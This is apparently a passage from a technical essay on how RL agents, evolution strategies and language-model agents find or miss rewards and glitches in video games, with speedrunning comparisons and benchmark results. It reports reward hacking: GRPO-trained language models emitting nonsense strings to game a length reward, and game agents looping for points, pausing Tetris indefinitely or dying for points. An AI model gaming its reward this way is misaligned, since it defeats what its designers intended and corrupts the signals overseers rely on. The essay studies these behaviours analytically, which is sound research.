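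Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained OpenAI's evolution strategy and three variants of it on Q*bert, with five runs each. The median scores ranged from 1,075 to 1,400 points, so at least three of the five runs of each method found nothing close to the glitch, though one or two could have scored much higher. Evolution strategies therefore often miss the glitch too.

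Some later gradient-based agents have very high scores in Q*bert, but it is still unclear whether those scores come from the glitch or from ordinary play. A mean of several hundred thousand points could come from an agent that completes many levels or from one that triggers the blinking platforms in some of its episodes. Individual episode scores would help distinguish the two, since the glitch produced a few episodes near a million and many low ones. The number of levels completed would be better evidence, because the game stays on the first level while the platforms are blinking.

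High averages can also mislead because of bugs in the game. When Toromanoff and colleagues trained Rainbow on Asterix, its score rose to a million and then collapsed to seemingly random values, although the agent was playing almost perfectly. The cause was the same counter bug that the Go-Explore agents ran into in Montezuma's Revenge.

Gradient-trained agents, like evolved ones, can learn to die for points. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes some that do this in Road Runner to repeat part of the first level.

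### Seaquest, Enduro and novelty

In two of the eight games, most of the evolutionary runs settled on poor strategies. The player in Seaquest controls a submarine that has to surface for oxygen. Chrabaszcz and colleagues' agents dived to the bottom, fired left and right, and died when the oxygen ran out. In Enduro, a racing game, they accelerated and stayed in the middle of the road, so they kept hitting the cars in front and bouncing back. Both strategies are easy to find and score much better than random play, which makes them hard to beat with a small change in the weights.

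Such and colleagues collected scores for several methods, including random search and a genetic algorithm of their own:

| Game | DQN | A3C | OpenAI's evolution strategy | Random search | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 5,861 | 2,355 | 1,390 | 503 | 798 |
| Enduro | 729 | −82 | 95 | 36 | 60 |
| Frostbite | 797 | 191 | 370 | 1,164 | 4,536 |
| Venture | 163 | 23 | 760 | 488 | 969 |

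DQN's lead in the first two games is especially striking because it trained on 200 million frames, while the other methods trained on a billion. But A3C, which also uses gradients, did even worse than evolution in Enduro, so gradients alone do not explain DQN's success there.

Conti and colleagues tried to get evolution out of these dead ends with novelty search, which rewards a network for behaving differently from earlier ones. They described a network's behaviour by recording the console's 128 bytes of memory at every step of an episode. The network's novelty was the average distance between this record and the most similar records in an archive. Novelty search resembles an exploration bonus, but scores a whole episode instead of a single state.

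In Seaquest, ordinary evolution strategies levelled off at a median of 960 points, and the agent never came up for air. Surfacing gives up points for a while but lets the player earn many more later. Networks trained on novelty alone learned to surface in all five runs, but scored only 1,045 because they had no incentive to shoot well. A method that gave novelty and game score equal weight reached 2,330.

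A third method started by optimizing only the score and gave novelty more weight whenever progress stalled. It also got stuck at 960 points, because it adjusted the weights only once every 50 rounds of updates and the run ended after 200 rounds. When it adjusted them every 10 rounds, it did as well as the method with equal weights.

A method that finds an obscure glitch in one game can miss a basic reward in another. In Montezuma's Revenge, ordinary evolution and all three novelty-search variants had a median score of 0. Salimans and colleagues' strategy also scored 0 there and in Pitfall. Changing a network's weights evidently does not make the first key in Montezuma's Revenge easy to reach, even when novelty is measured from the console's full memory.

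### Genetic algorithms and random search

The genetic algorithm of Such and colleagues keeps a population of 1,000 networks. The best networks in each round become parents, and each new network is a copy of a randomly chosen parent with noise added to its weights. The single best network also passes to the next round unchanged. The algorithm can therefore preserve a rare find intact, whereas the canonical strategy moves only about 8% of the way towards it. It is unknown whether this would help with the blinking platforms, because Q*bert was not among the 13 games that Such and colleagues tested.

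Across those games, the genetic algorithm, DQN and OpenAI's evolution strategy each had the best score in three, and A3C had the best score in four. More surprisingly, random search beat DQN in three games and A3C in six, even though it just generates many networks with random weights and keeps the best, without learning from one network to the next.

The most telling case is Frostbite, in which the player jumps between rows of moving ice floes to build an igloo and gets a large reward for entering it once it is finished. In less than an hour, random search found a network that made three trips down four rows and back up, completed the igloo and entered it immediately. It then did the same on a harder level. The network scored 3,620 points in that game. Its median score over 200 new games with different starts was 3,170, so it had not simply memorized one sequence of moves. For comparison,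 DQN averaged 797 points.

This network shows the consistent behaviour that random actions rarely produce. Some random networks routinely make long sequences of jumps that seem almost impossible to find by guessing each jump separately. Such and colleagues conclude that some Atari games may be much easier than the scores of leading gradient-based agents suggest.

However, this result does not show that gradient-based training cannot find these rewards. The comparison used the original DQN, and stronger gradient-based agents have since done much better. For example, in Ali Taïga and colleagues' tests, Rainbow with ordinary random exploration scored 1,592 in Venture, while the genetic algorithm scored 1,422 after 6 billion frames. We also cannot tell from DQN's low average score in Frostbite whether it never entered an igloo or occasionally did so without learning from it.

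### Evolution strategies for language models

Researchers have also used evolution strategies to fine-tune language models, which means training an existing model further on a particular task. Early attempts adjusted only a few weights, such as those in a model's last layer. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) adjusted every weight in models with up to 8 billion weights, using only 30 copies per update. Each copy's influence on the update depends on how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the average. If one copy gets a reward and the other 29 get nothing, the successful copy has half the total influence, compared with 8% under the canonical strategy.

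Qiu and colleagues compared this method with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common policy-gradient method that scores each answer against its group's average. One task was to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target value. The smallest model initially solved 0.1% of these problems. GRPO raised this to at most 0.5%, while the evolution strategy reached 14.4% with the same number of training evaluations. They suggest that such a weak model rarely samples a good answer to learn from, whereas changing its weights can directly create a better model. Random networks have the same advantage in Frostbite.

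They also studied reward hacking, getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. They trained a 7-billion-weight model to give short answers, and the reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer, so meaningless text of the right length could earn the maximum reward. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols when there was little or no penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour. A larger penalty prevented this. Models trained with the evolution strategy never produced such strings, even without a penalty, and their average reward was about as high as with GRPO.

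Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. GRPO makes a random choice at every word, so it has many chances to find a symbol that games the reward. An evolution strategy improves the average reward of a neighbourhood of networks, and a hack that works for only one network would not raise that average much. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs direct evidence. The experiment covers one task, with four runs per setting.

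The Q*bert result is a reason for caution about the second explanation. In Q*bert, an evolution strategy settled on an exploit so fragile that the final network missed it in 22 of 30 test episodes. The incentives also differed, because the blinking platforms earned far more reward than ordinary play, while nonsense of the right length earned no more than a correct short answer. The evolution strategy gave up no reward by answering properly, so its good behaviour on the answering task does not show that it would pass over a hack that earned more.

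There is little other work to compare this with. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) notes that methods that randomize the weights have largely been absent from language-model training with automatically checked answers. Studies disagree about the side effects of evolution strategies. At similar rewards, Qiu and colleagues' models stayed closer to the original model's behaviour than models trained with GRPO did. But *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Abdi and colleagues in which evolution strategies caused significantly more forgetting than GRPO in two models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights.

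The copies also may not show what the updated model will do. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) studies training steps in which every copy scores worse than the model it came from, yet training still produces a better model. This can happen because the update depends on differences between the copies' scores. Random changes to billions of weights may harm every copy, but averaging cancels much of the damage and keeps the direction in which the copies did less badly. Researchers therefore have to test the updated model as well as the copies to find out whether it exploits its reward.

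## Speedrun exploits and the glitches agents do find

Speedrunners try to finish a game as fast as possible, and many of their fastest runs rely on glitches. Some of these glitches save time only after a series of exactly timed inputs, so an agent that learns from reward is unlikely to stumble on them. But agents have found other glitches without help, including the one in Q*bert.

### The flagpole glitch, input by input

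Most levels of Super Mario Bros., Nintendo's 1985 platform game, end at a flagpole. Mario grabs the pole, waits for the flag to come down and walks to a castle. If he grabs the pole from inside the solid block at its base, the game skips lowering the flag. Human speedrunners use this flagpole glitch in up to three levels. Motherboard's *The 33 Year Quest for the Perfect Run of Super Mario Bros* reports that the glitch took about a second off their runs, which last just under five minutes.

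TASVideos, a site for speedruns that people script frame by frame, explains how Mario can get into the block. When he slightly overlaps a solid object, the game pushes him opposite to the direction he is steering. If the player steers away from the block at the right moment, the game pushes Mario further in.

A guide by the speedrunner Darpey, in *Gif Tutorial (large file sizes)*, gives these inputs for the first level:

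1. Land on the first pixel of the third block from the top of the final staircase, without holding B, the run button.
2. On the first frame that shows Mario running, hold only right.
3. For exactly the next two frames, hold B as well.
4. On the frame after that, start a full jump, and hold all the buttons until the jump is over.
5. At the flagpole block, release A and B and hold left for exactly three frames.
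6. Jump on the fourth frame.

The game runs at about 60 frames per second, and the guide fixes the input on eight of them: one in step 2, two in step 3, one for the start of the jump, three in step 5 and one for the last jump. If we count only left, right, A and B, and exclude left and right together, there are 12 possible inputs per frame. An agent choosing among them at random would get all eight frames right about once in 430 million attempts, even if it had landed on the right pixel and held the buttons throughout the jump. Darpey notes that a correct jump gets Mario into the block even if the player makes a mistake afterwards. Of the eight frames, this depends on only the first four, which the agent would get right about once in 21,000 attempts.

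The game divides each pixel into 16 subpixels, which the screen does not show. The speedrunner Darbian told Motherboard that Mario can enter the block only from certain subpixel positions. Simply running and jumping through the first level puts him in the wrong ones. Two attempts can therefore look identical but have different results, and an agent trained only on screen images may be unable to tell them apart.

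Even a perfect flagpole glitch may save no time. Between levels, the game waits for the next multiple of 21 frames, so a player can gain time only in steps of about 0.35 seconds. According to Darpey, a fast player gains a step in the first level only if they also played an earlier section, with coins and a pipe, within four frames of perfect. Otherwise the wait cancels out the saving. An agent rewarded for its finishing time could therefore perform the whole glitch and get no extra reward. An agent trained on the game's score would have a reason to avoid the glitch, because touching the pole from inside the block earns only 100 points, and a high grab normally earns far more.

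Many agents could not perform the glitch at all. The Atari agents in earlier sections usually choose an action every four frames, so they cannot press a button for only two or three. In *We Call This Controller Skip*, Cook, Charity and colleagues (2025) point out that a well-known competition for Mario-playing programs asks each program for an input only 25 times a second. They also note that competitions for Pac-Man programs used a researcher's copy of the game, which lacked the original's final-level bug. Speedrunners of Resident Evil 7 change the frame rate in the settings menu during a run, and Cook and colleagues know of no game-playing agent that has had access to such settings. In these cases the agent cannot use the exploit, so it does not count as unfound reward.

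### An exploit that random search did find

The spike jump in Celeste Classic, a small platform game from 2015, takes far fewer inputs. Spikes kill the player only if she is moving towards them, so she can dash up through a row of spikes from below and touch the floor there, which lets her dash in mid-air again. She then jumps off and dashes across the rest of the pit.

Cook and colleagues tested whether a program could find this trick by pressing random buttons. Their training version of the game put the player back beside the spikes after every attempt, and they scored each attempt with an objective function. To simplify the search, they let the program change its inputs only on every fifth frame. The program rediscovered the spike jump after a short series of attempts.

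The starting position accounted for much of the program's success, as it did in the backward training that Salimans and Chen used for Montezuma's Revenge. Cook and colleagues also warn that finding a known trick again is easier than finding a new one. To make the program look for another way across, they would have to rule out the spike jump, which is difficult because a player can perform it with many different timings and extra, useless inputs.

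### How people hunt for glitches

Speedrunners knew about the flagpole glitch before anyone could perform it by hand. TASVideos credits the discovery to a player called klmz, and the glitch first appeared in tool-assisted speedruns, whose makers write out the inputs for every frame and let software play them back. Cook and colleagues stress that people do this work themselves, without AI search. Working frame by frame, they notice details that nobody would see in normal play.

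Human players thought the flagpole glitch was too precise for them until late 2016, when a speedrunner called Sockfolder used an emulator to work out how to reach a suitable subpixel position with inputs a person could manage. Players now practise such tricks from save states, which let them repeat the same few seconds without replaying what comes before. Darbian estimates that on a good day a top player succeeds about 30% of the time in each of the three levels. Combined with his estimates for the hard tricks in four other levels, this means a player would get through all seven about once in 2,700 runs. A player who knows the inputs is still far more likely to succeed than an agent that has to guess them.

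Knowledge of the program can also explain a whole family of glitches. Saradoc's *Useful Glitches* describes how one variable in Super Mario Bros., which changes as the screen scrolls, determines where every pipe and vine on the screen leads. In the last level, a player can walk a little past a pipe, turn around and enter it, and come out further ahead instead of back at the start. Anyone who understands the variable can look for other pipes where the trick might work. Glitch hunters also try techniques from other games, because many games share parts of their code.

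Other discoveries start by accident. GamesRadar's *Super Mario Bros 2 player crashes the game* reports that in March 2025 a casual player called LuigiSidekick crashed The Lost Levels, the Japanese sequel to Super Mario Bros., and posted a clip. Speedrunners recognized that the crash might allow arbitrary code execution, in which the console runs instructions that the player enters through the controller. *Submission #10211* (HappyLee, 2026) credits one player with confirming the possibility, another with working out which inputs to use and a third with building the first complete run. The latest version is 19.25 seconds faster than the best tool-assisted run without the exploit.

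That success prompted a search for something similar in the original Super Mario Bros., and players found it about 40 years after the game's release. Time Extension's *It's A Glitch That Makes Anything Possible* (2026) relays Polygon's report of the discovery. The player who started the project, threecreepio, had expected to confirm that no such glitch was possible. The team worked on the Japanese disk version, which the console loads into memory that the running game can overwrite.

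Their route begins in a glitched area called the minus world, where the game reads part of its own code as a list of enemies that includes several Bowsers. Each Bowser takes up two places in the game's table of enemies, and if only one is free, the game writes into memory beyond the table. From April to October 2025, threecreepio tried combinations of enemies but could not fill the table at the right moment. On Christmas Day, four players set up a chat to work on the problem. During one conversation, threecreepio realized that the game replaces enemies called Goombas with Buzzy Beetles once a player has finished it, and that Buzzy Beetles turn to face Mario when they land. A player could use this to lead a beetle to Bowser and fill the last place.

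The resulting error makes the console read instructions from its graphics chip, and the height of a squid on the screen determines what it reads. A player called OnehundredthCoin reloaded the same saved moment to test all 256 possible values. About 20 of them changed the game's memory in ways that might help. threecreepio checked each one against a disassembly, a readable listing of the game's code, but the most promising option didn't work. Then a teammate, Simplistic6502, noted that playing as Luigi instead of Mario would shift some of the changes by one byte. One of the shifted changes corrupts the code for mushrooms. When a mushroom then rises out of a block, the console can run button presses as instructions, and 12 frames of exact inputs are enough to start the game's ending.

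The exploit does not save time so far, because setting it up takes longer than finishing the game normally. The speedrunner Kosmic, who took part, told Polygon that it was more about "the achievement of making it possible". An agent rewarded for speed would have received no reward for the intermediate discoveries, and using the finished exploit would have lowered its reward.

The players could keep going for a year without such a reward because they could tell from the code how close each failed attempt had come. They returned to saved states, as Go-Explore does, but chose what to try next based on their understanding of the program.

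### QWOP and Trackmania

QWOP is a browser game in which the player controls a sprinter's thighs with the Q and W keys and his calves with O and P. Most beginners fall within a few steps. An agent described by DigiKey, an electronics distributor, learned to scoot along the ground, which is safe but slow, and never took proper strides. It also struggled to get past the hurdle at 50 metres.

Wesley Liao trained a better agent in 2021, with considerable human help. Gizmodo's *An AI Was Taught to Play the World's Hardest Video Game* reports that he eventually contacted Kurodo, one of the fastest QWOP players, who recorded 50 runs for him. The most successful agent played by itself for 25 hours, learned from Kurodo's runs for 15 hours, and then played by itself for another 25 hours. It covered the 100 metres in 1 minute 8 seconds, when the human record was 48 seconds.

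Liao also based part of the reward on advice about running. According to Gizmodo's *40 Hours of Training Was All an AI Needed*, the first agent's reward discouraged a low torso, up-and-down movement and bending the knees too much. A second agent learned from the first and received reward only for forward speed. After another 40 hours of training, it finished in 47.34 seconds, one second faster than the human record at the time. Human players have since lowered the record to 45.53 seconds.

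A later project shows why scooting is hard to unlearn. The reward in smanolloff, in *qwop-gym*, a version of the game for training agents, is at each step

R = C_s · Δs/Δt − (C_t/C_f) · Δt

where Δs is the distance covered, Δt the time it took, C_f the number of frames per step, and C_s and C_t set the weights of speed and time. By default, finishing adds 50 and falling subtracts 10. A runner who scoots earns reward at almost every step and rarely pays for a fall. An agent that begins to stride will probably fall more often at first, so the updates discourage the movements it would need to practise. Once it can stride without falling, every small gain in speed earns more reward. Liao's reward differed in detail, but this may be why his second agent needed no further advice on form.

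These reports do not prove that Liao's agent could never have learned the stride alone. DigiKey's article says he needed recorded play to beat the human record, but neither Gizmodo article mentions a control run with equal training and no recordings. The best agent in the later project finished in 5.3 seconds of game time, compared with a human record of 4.6. The project's description lists several training methods, including imitation, but does not specify whether this agent had seen human runs. If it had not, an agent can get close to expert speed in QWOP without demonstrations.

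Human examples can also narrow an agent's search. Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues found in *SPEEDRUNBENCH* that language-model agents tended to stay close to the route of any run they received as a starting point.

In the racing game Trackmania, an agent seems to have improved more steadily. The YouTuber Yosh trained it on the game's first track, where a player called Eddie had held the record of 23.79 seconds for two years. Dexerto's *YouTuber uses AI to shatter Trackmania’s untouchable record* reports that the agent matched the developers' target time after more than 3,000 attempts. After 400 hours it was consistently within hundredths of a second of the record, which it eventually beat. Trackmania is therefore not a second example of an agent that missed a technique until people supplied it. A slightly better line through a corner saves time immediately, so an agent can approach a record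 through many small improvements.

### Exploits that agents found on their own

The boat-racing game CoastRunners awards points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI trained an agent on it that drove in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Kotaku's *AIs Are Getting Better At Playing Video Games...By Cheating* reports that Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher, calls this a classic case in her collection of agents that exploit their reward.

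The same article describes an agent from OpenAI's Retro Contest, in which participants trained agents on Sonic the Hedgehog. The agent finished underwater levels faster by slipping through walls. It found these shortcuts while trying to move right, towards the end of the level, which suggests it was rewarded for progress to the right. The article describes its goal more loosely, as raising the score and finishing quickly.

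Tom Murphy built a program that learned to raise the score in various Nintendo games. In Tetris, each piece earned a few points just for landing, so the program dropped pieces as fast as it could and made no attempt to clear lines. When the next piece would have ended the game, it paused the game and left it paused. Both behaviors defeat the point of playing Tetris, but discovering either takes at most one or two button presses.

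### Why some exploits are easier to find

An agent earns reward sooner for moving towards these exploits than for moving towards the flagpole glitch. Rewards along the way shorten the search, as they did in the corridor with thirty choices. If each of the flagpole glitch's eight exact frames earned reward immediately, and one success were enough to learn each frame's input, an agent pressing buttons at random would need about 96 attempts instead of 430 million.

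The CoastRunners boat gets points for the first target it hits, and more if it turns back and hits that target again, so it can improve its circle a little at a time. The Sonic agent presumably already tended to push right when it met a wall, and a small variation in its movement got it through to the other side, where it kept earning reward. In QWOP, by contrast, early attempts at a stride probably lose more reward than they gain.

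Random search could find the whole spike jump from a nearby starting point, even though the first dash and landing gain the player nothing. Whether an agent finds a trick depends on how many inputs that earn nothing or lose reward lie between its present behaviour and the first gain, and on how exact those inputs have to be. The Q*bert glitch also fits this explanation. Kotaku says that players have reproduced it in tool-assisted runs by stepping on certain blocks before the level changes, so an agent that already completes the level may need to vary only its last few moves.

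This account also predicts that the same exploit can be easy for one agent to learn and very hard for another. An agent that already plays Super Mario Bros. within a few frames of perfect would at least gain time whenever it happened to perform the flagpole glitch. A weaker agent might perform it by luck and learn nothing, because the wait between levels could cancel out the time saved.

### Few agents have had the chance

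The explanation fits the cases above, but it comes from those same few cases. Cook and colleagues describe research on AI for speedrunning as rare, citing one paper on choosing the order of tasks in a run and one on training a Pac-Man agent for speed. None of the projects discussed here trained an agent for speed on the original Super Mario Bros. with control over every frame. The odds calculated for the flagpole glitch are therefore an estimate of how hard it would be to find, not the result of a failed attempt.

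The published cases are also a biased sample. An agent that drives in circles for points makes a good story and can end up in Krakovna's collection, but developers have little reason to write about one that spends weeks running past a known shortcut, since it looks like any other mediocre player. When people say that agents "never found" an exploit, they often know only that nobody has reported an agent finding it.

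## Language-model agents that already know about games

An agent that starts with random weights can learn about a reward only by collecting it, but a language model can also learn about one from text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of documents. If a game is popular, those documents probably include walkthroughs, forum threads and speedrunning guides for it, so the model may be able to describe the way to a treasure before it has played the game.

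### How pretraining changes the search

The earlier argument about two copies of a game, identical except for the size of one reward, assumes that the agent learns only from observations and scores. If each copy had its own published walkthrough, language models trained on different walkthroughs could play differently from the first move.

Pretraining can help even if nobody has written about the game. A model that has read about ladders is likely to try going up or down one, as a human beginner would. In the corridor with thirty choices, an agent that presses the correct button 90% of the time reaches the prize about once in 24 attempts, while random play needs about a billion. At 99% per press, the agent succeeds in 74% of attempts. Even patchy knowledge can therefore be enough for ordinary training to work, because training only needs some successful episodes to learn from.

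A confident mistake about even one position can make success rare, though. Suppose the model is wrong about one position and presses the correct button there only 1% of the time. Its success rate drops from 74% to 0.75%, even though it is still nearly always right at the other 29 positions. Fujinuma and colleagues mention a real error of this kind, in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while playing Pokémon, confused two versions of the game and expected to need tea where its version required soda.

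A language model can also learn from failed attempts without any change to its weights, because its input can include a record of them. In the corridor, it could write down which button worked at each position and continue from there. Whether a model does this depends on the model and on its harness, the software that connects it to the game and may provide memory, maps and other tools.

Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in 406 hours. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) caution in *The PokeAgent Challenge* that such demonstrations used different games and harnesses, so it is hard to tell how much of the success was due to the model.

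### Go-Explore with a language model making the choices

The original Go-Explore chose saved positions by a formula, explored from them at random and used fixed rules to decide which new positions to keep. Lu, Hu and Clune (2024), in *Intelligent Go-Explore*, replaced all three with questions to a language model, GPT-4:

1. Which position in the archive is the most promising?
2. Which action should the agent try next, given the actions it has already tried from this position?
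3. Is the new position interesting enough to keep?

The third question addresses a weakness of the original. In Pitfall, the search without game knowledge stalled because it treated different places as the same one. A language model might distinguish two similar rooms by itself. However, Lu and colleagues tested their method on a number puzzle, a simple grid world called BabyAI and text adventures, not on Pitfall or Montezuma's Revenge.

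In the number puzzle Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by basic arithmetic to make 24. There are at most 1,152 sequences of operations, so a program can try them all. Intelligent Go-Explore solved all 100 test problems within 150 operations each and reached that success rate 70.8% faster than depth-first search, which follows one line of calculation to its end before backing up. Other agents built on the same language model, but without the archive, did well at first and then levelled off at a lower success rate than depth-first search.

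These agents had the same knowledge of arithmetic, so knowledge alone did not make them search thoroughly. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to the archive and a more varied choice of actions. In a text adventure that required a long route to a coin, only Intelligent Go-Explore found the best paths. The agents that missed them included Reflexion, which reviews its previous failed attempt before trying again.

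Like the original Go-Explore, the method returns to saved states, so its results do not show how well a language model explores a game it cannot rewind.

### Programs that predict Montezuma's Revenge

A language model can also help an agent by writing a program that predicts what the game will do next. The agent tries plans in the program before using them in the game. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on Montezuma's Revenge.

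Their system asks a language model to write many small programs, called experts, each of which covers one rule. One expert might predict that the player dies on touching a skull, and another that pressing left on a platform moves the player left at a certain speed. The system combines their predictions by multiplication:

p(next state | history) ∝ p₁^θ₁ · p₂^θ₂ · p₃^θ₃ · …

Here pᵢ is the probability that expert i gives to a possible next state, and θᵢ is the expert's weight. An expert that makes no prediction about some feature of the game gives every value of that feature the same probability, so it does not affect the result. The system adjusts the weights to fit what it has observed and deletes experts with very low weights. For Montezuma's Revenge, the finished model had more than 4,000 lines of code. An earlier system, WorldCoder, tried to write a single program for the whole game.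 That program had fewer than 100 lines and predicted that the player could fly around the map.

PoE-World started from a demonstration of less than a minute that showed how the game works but earned no points. After at most 3,000 further steps of play, it scored 100 points by taking the first key. It also took the key in a rearranged version of the room with more ladders and enemies, without a new demonstration. WorldCoder, PPO after 20 million steps, and a language model that chose the actions directly all scored 0 in both versions.

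The planning succeeded in only 5 of 9 attempts in the original room and 4 of 9 in the rearranged one. Without extra rules that excluded physically impossible scenes, it succeeded in only 2 of 9 attempts in each room.

PPO's score of zero is weak evidence that it never found the reward. Random play takes the key often enough that 20 million steps should have included some successes, so PPO may have taken the key without learning how to do it again. The language model's score of zero is more informative about prior knowledge, because Montezuma's Revenge is a famous game and its first room is well documented. Whatever the model had learned about the game from text did not get the player to the key.

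PoE-World also had help with the part of the task where agents usually fail. It received a list of the objects on the screen from a detector that the researchers had corrected by hand for this game. Piriyakulkij and colleagues say that their system does not address exploration or learning what earns reward, and they describe planning as starting from a given reward function. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can help an agent work out how to reach a reward, but not that it can discover a reward nobody has specified.

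### The race to the first gym

The PokéAgent Challenge, a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, included a speedrunning track in Pokémon Emerald. Agents had to beat the first gym leader, Roxanne, as fast as possible. Each of the 15 milestones along the route counted as one point of reward. The game kept running while the agent decided what to do, so slow reasoning made the run longer.

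Six of the 22 teams with valid submissions finished the route. The table shows some of their times alongside human times and the result of the organizers' best language-model agent.

| Player | Time (h:mm:ss) |
|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner | 0:18:00 |
| Heatz, the winning team | 0:40:13 |
| Average human | 1:22:05 |
| Best team relying on a language model and harness alone | 1:29:17 |
| Organizers' harness with Gemini 3 Flash, average | about 2:24:00 |

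Heatz used a language model to divide the route into subgoals and write a script for each. The team then trained neural networks to imitate the scripts. This gave the networks a working route to start from, much as a recorded playthrough did for Salimans and Chen's agent in Montezuma's Revenge, and reinforcement learning then made the route faster. The final agent also spent less time on each decision because it no longer had to consult a large model at every step. Another team, Deepest, needed only 649 actions compared with Heatz's 1,608, but came fifth because its agent took longer over each one.

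The second-place team used only reinforcement learning, training its agent with a version of PPO and rewarding it for reaching milestones. An agent can therefore finish this route without having read about Pokémon, if someone who knows the game has set rewards along the way.

Karten and colleagues report that language models without a harness made effectively no progress. They wandered around, repeated actions that had failed or got stuck in conversations. General-purpose coding agents also lost track of what they had already done, even with models that succeeded in the organizers' harness. These models date from 2025 and early 2026. In the SpeedrunBench experiments, newer models using the coding agent OpenCode have since reached the first gym badge in Pokémon Blue. Karten and colleagues used a different game, so comparing the two results does not measure how much the models have improved.

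### SpeedrunBench and the effect of a starting run

SpeedrunBench is a set of speedrunning tests by researchers at Patronus AI, the University of Washington and the Institute of Science Tokyo. The October 2026 version covers nine games and more than ten language models, in three settings:

- Online: the agent sees the current screen and chooses the next action or a short series of actions.
- Offline from scratch: the agent writes out the button presses for an entire run, one for each frame. The software plays them back and reports how long the run took or, if it failed, how far it got. The agent then edits the run and tries again, usually for 200 turns.
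- Offline from a seed: the agent does the same, but starts with a run that already reaches the goal.

In the online setting, three models reached the first gym badge in Pokémon Blue. Claude Opus 5 took 160,021 frames, GPT-5.6 Sol 283,474 and Grok 4.6 477,140. Claude Opus 5 lost some time on the two occasions when all its Pokémon fainted. The agents found the reward, but they took roughly four to twelve times as long as the human record of about 40,435 frames, or roughly 11 minutes.

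The offline settings resemble tool-assisted speedrunning, because the agent can set every input exactly and try again after a mistake. But Fujinuma and colleagues compare the results with records that people set in real time, which favours the agents. These tests are also easier than Montezuma's Revenge, because the agent gets useful feedback from failed runs. It learns that it has made progress when it gets Mario a little further to the right, whereas an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge gets no points for climbing the first ladder.

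In the platform game SuperTux, agents did far better when they started from scratch than when they started from a slow seed run, which took 9,498 frames to finish the first level. The table shows how many frames each model needed for that level.

| Model | From scratch | From the seed | From the seed, with up to 200 trials per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,918 | 9,428 | 1,847 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1,951 | 9,094 | – |
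| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,980 | 9,123 | 2,009 |
| GLM 5.3 | 2,087 | 8,412 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 2,432 | 9,280 | 1,930 |
| GLM 5.2 | did not finish | 8,887 | 2,228 |

A model that started from the seed mostly made small changes to it and kept its slow route, even though the same models could find a route four times faster. In Super Mario Land, the best run from scratch took 2,835 frames, while the best run from a 6,017-frame human seed took 5,145. The scooting agent in QWOP got stuck in much the same way.

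Starting from scratch is sometimes worse. When GPT-5.6 Sol had no access to the files of the maze game Astray, its own route took 2,338 frames, compared with 1,697 for the available seed. In Mario Kart 64, no model finished a race from scratch.

The differences between individual models may also be partly luck. In an earlier draft, Fujinuma and colleagues reported that GLM 5.2 finished SuperTux from scratch in 2,405 frames and that Gemini 3.7 Flash failed. In the October version, Gemini finished and GLM 5.2 did not.

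### More trials instead of more knowledge

The last column of the table shows the results when agents could test up to 200 candidate runs before submitting one. Every model escaped the slow route, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro came within 7% of the human record. The earlier draft attributes one large time saving to cutting about ten wasted lives from the starting run, which required no unusual technique.

In Super Mario Land, GLM 5.2 needed 2,314 frames, within 3% of the record, compared with 5,643 without the extra trials. The run used about 220,000 trials over 114 hours, far more than the 40,000 that 200 turns of 200 trials would allow. The earlier draft describes the number of trials per turn as unlimited, which fits the total better.

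At this rate, the agent tested a new run about every two seconds. It probably didn't compose each one by reasoning about the game, so it presumably wrote a program to generate and test variations. If so, much of the improvement came from the kind of search that speedrunners do with saved states and Go-Explore does with random actions. The language model would have set up the search and decided what to vary.

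Two further experiments started from runs that were already very good. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol received a 2003 tool-assisted run of Super Mario Bros. that took 18,834 frames, and it saved three frames after 200 turns. The gain probably came in the last level, because the wait between levels cancels out most small gains. The 2003 run was no longer the best of its kind. In the other experiment, an agent combined two near-optimal runs into one that was 26 frames faster than either. This suggests that a second good example can help an agent identify which parts of the first are worth changing.

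### Testing whether familiarity helps

Fujinuma and colleagues tried to measure the effect of prior knowledge by comparing Pokémon Blue with Tuxemon, an open-source game in the same style that probably appears much less often in pretraining data. In each game, ten models started with an existing run that reached the first gym and tried to make it faster.

The results show no clear advantage for the familiar game. No model improved the Pokémon run by more than 1%, although that run was four times as long as the human record. In Tuxemon, GLM 5.3 saved 6.9% and Grok 4.6 saved 5.9%. But every model produced at least one faster run in Pokémon, while four of the ten never submitted a Tuxemon run that reached the gym. Models that did well in one game did not tend to do well in the other (rank correlation −0.18).

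The earlier draft had reported the opposite pattern, with a gain of 24.4% for Kimi K3 in Pokémon and a best result of 5.9% in Tuxemon. The large gain came from avoiding one defeat in the gym, so a single mistake in the starting run could decide the comparison. Also, Claude Opus 5 had played the starting run in Pokémon, while the one in Tuxemon was scripted and may have offered different opportunities to save time.

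Fujinuma and colleagues say the weak relationship between the two games is consistent with popular games being in the training data. It is equally consistent with differences between the games and random variation between runs. A better test would compare the same model on the same game with and without a written guide.

### Games without a walkthrough

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of games built for testing AI, so agents cannot rely on published walkthroughs. Fujinuma and colleagues cite it as evidence that finishing games is still difficult for leading models, but scores have risen quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the benchmark in March, reports that humans can solve all its environments, while the best leading model at the time scored 0.50%. The foundation's July results for *Claude Opus 5* show a score of 30.16%.

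In September, the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's newest model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is used for every company's models. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, which is the text and other input the model can use when choosing an action, including its record of earlier play. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison between models.

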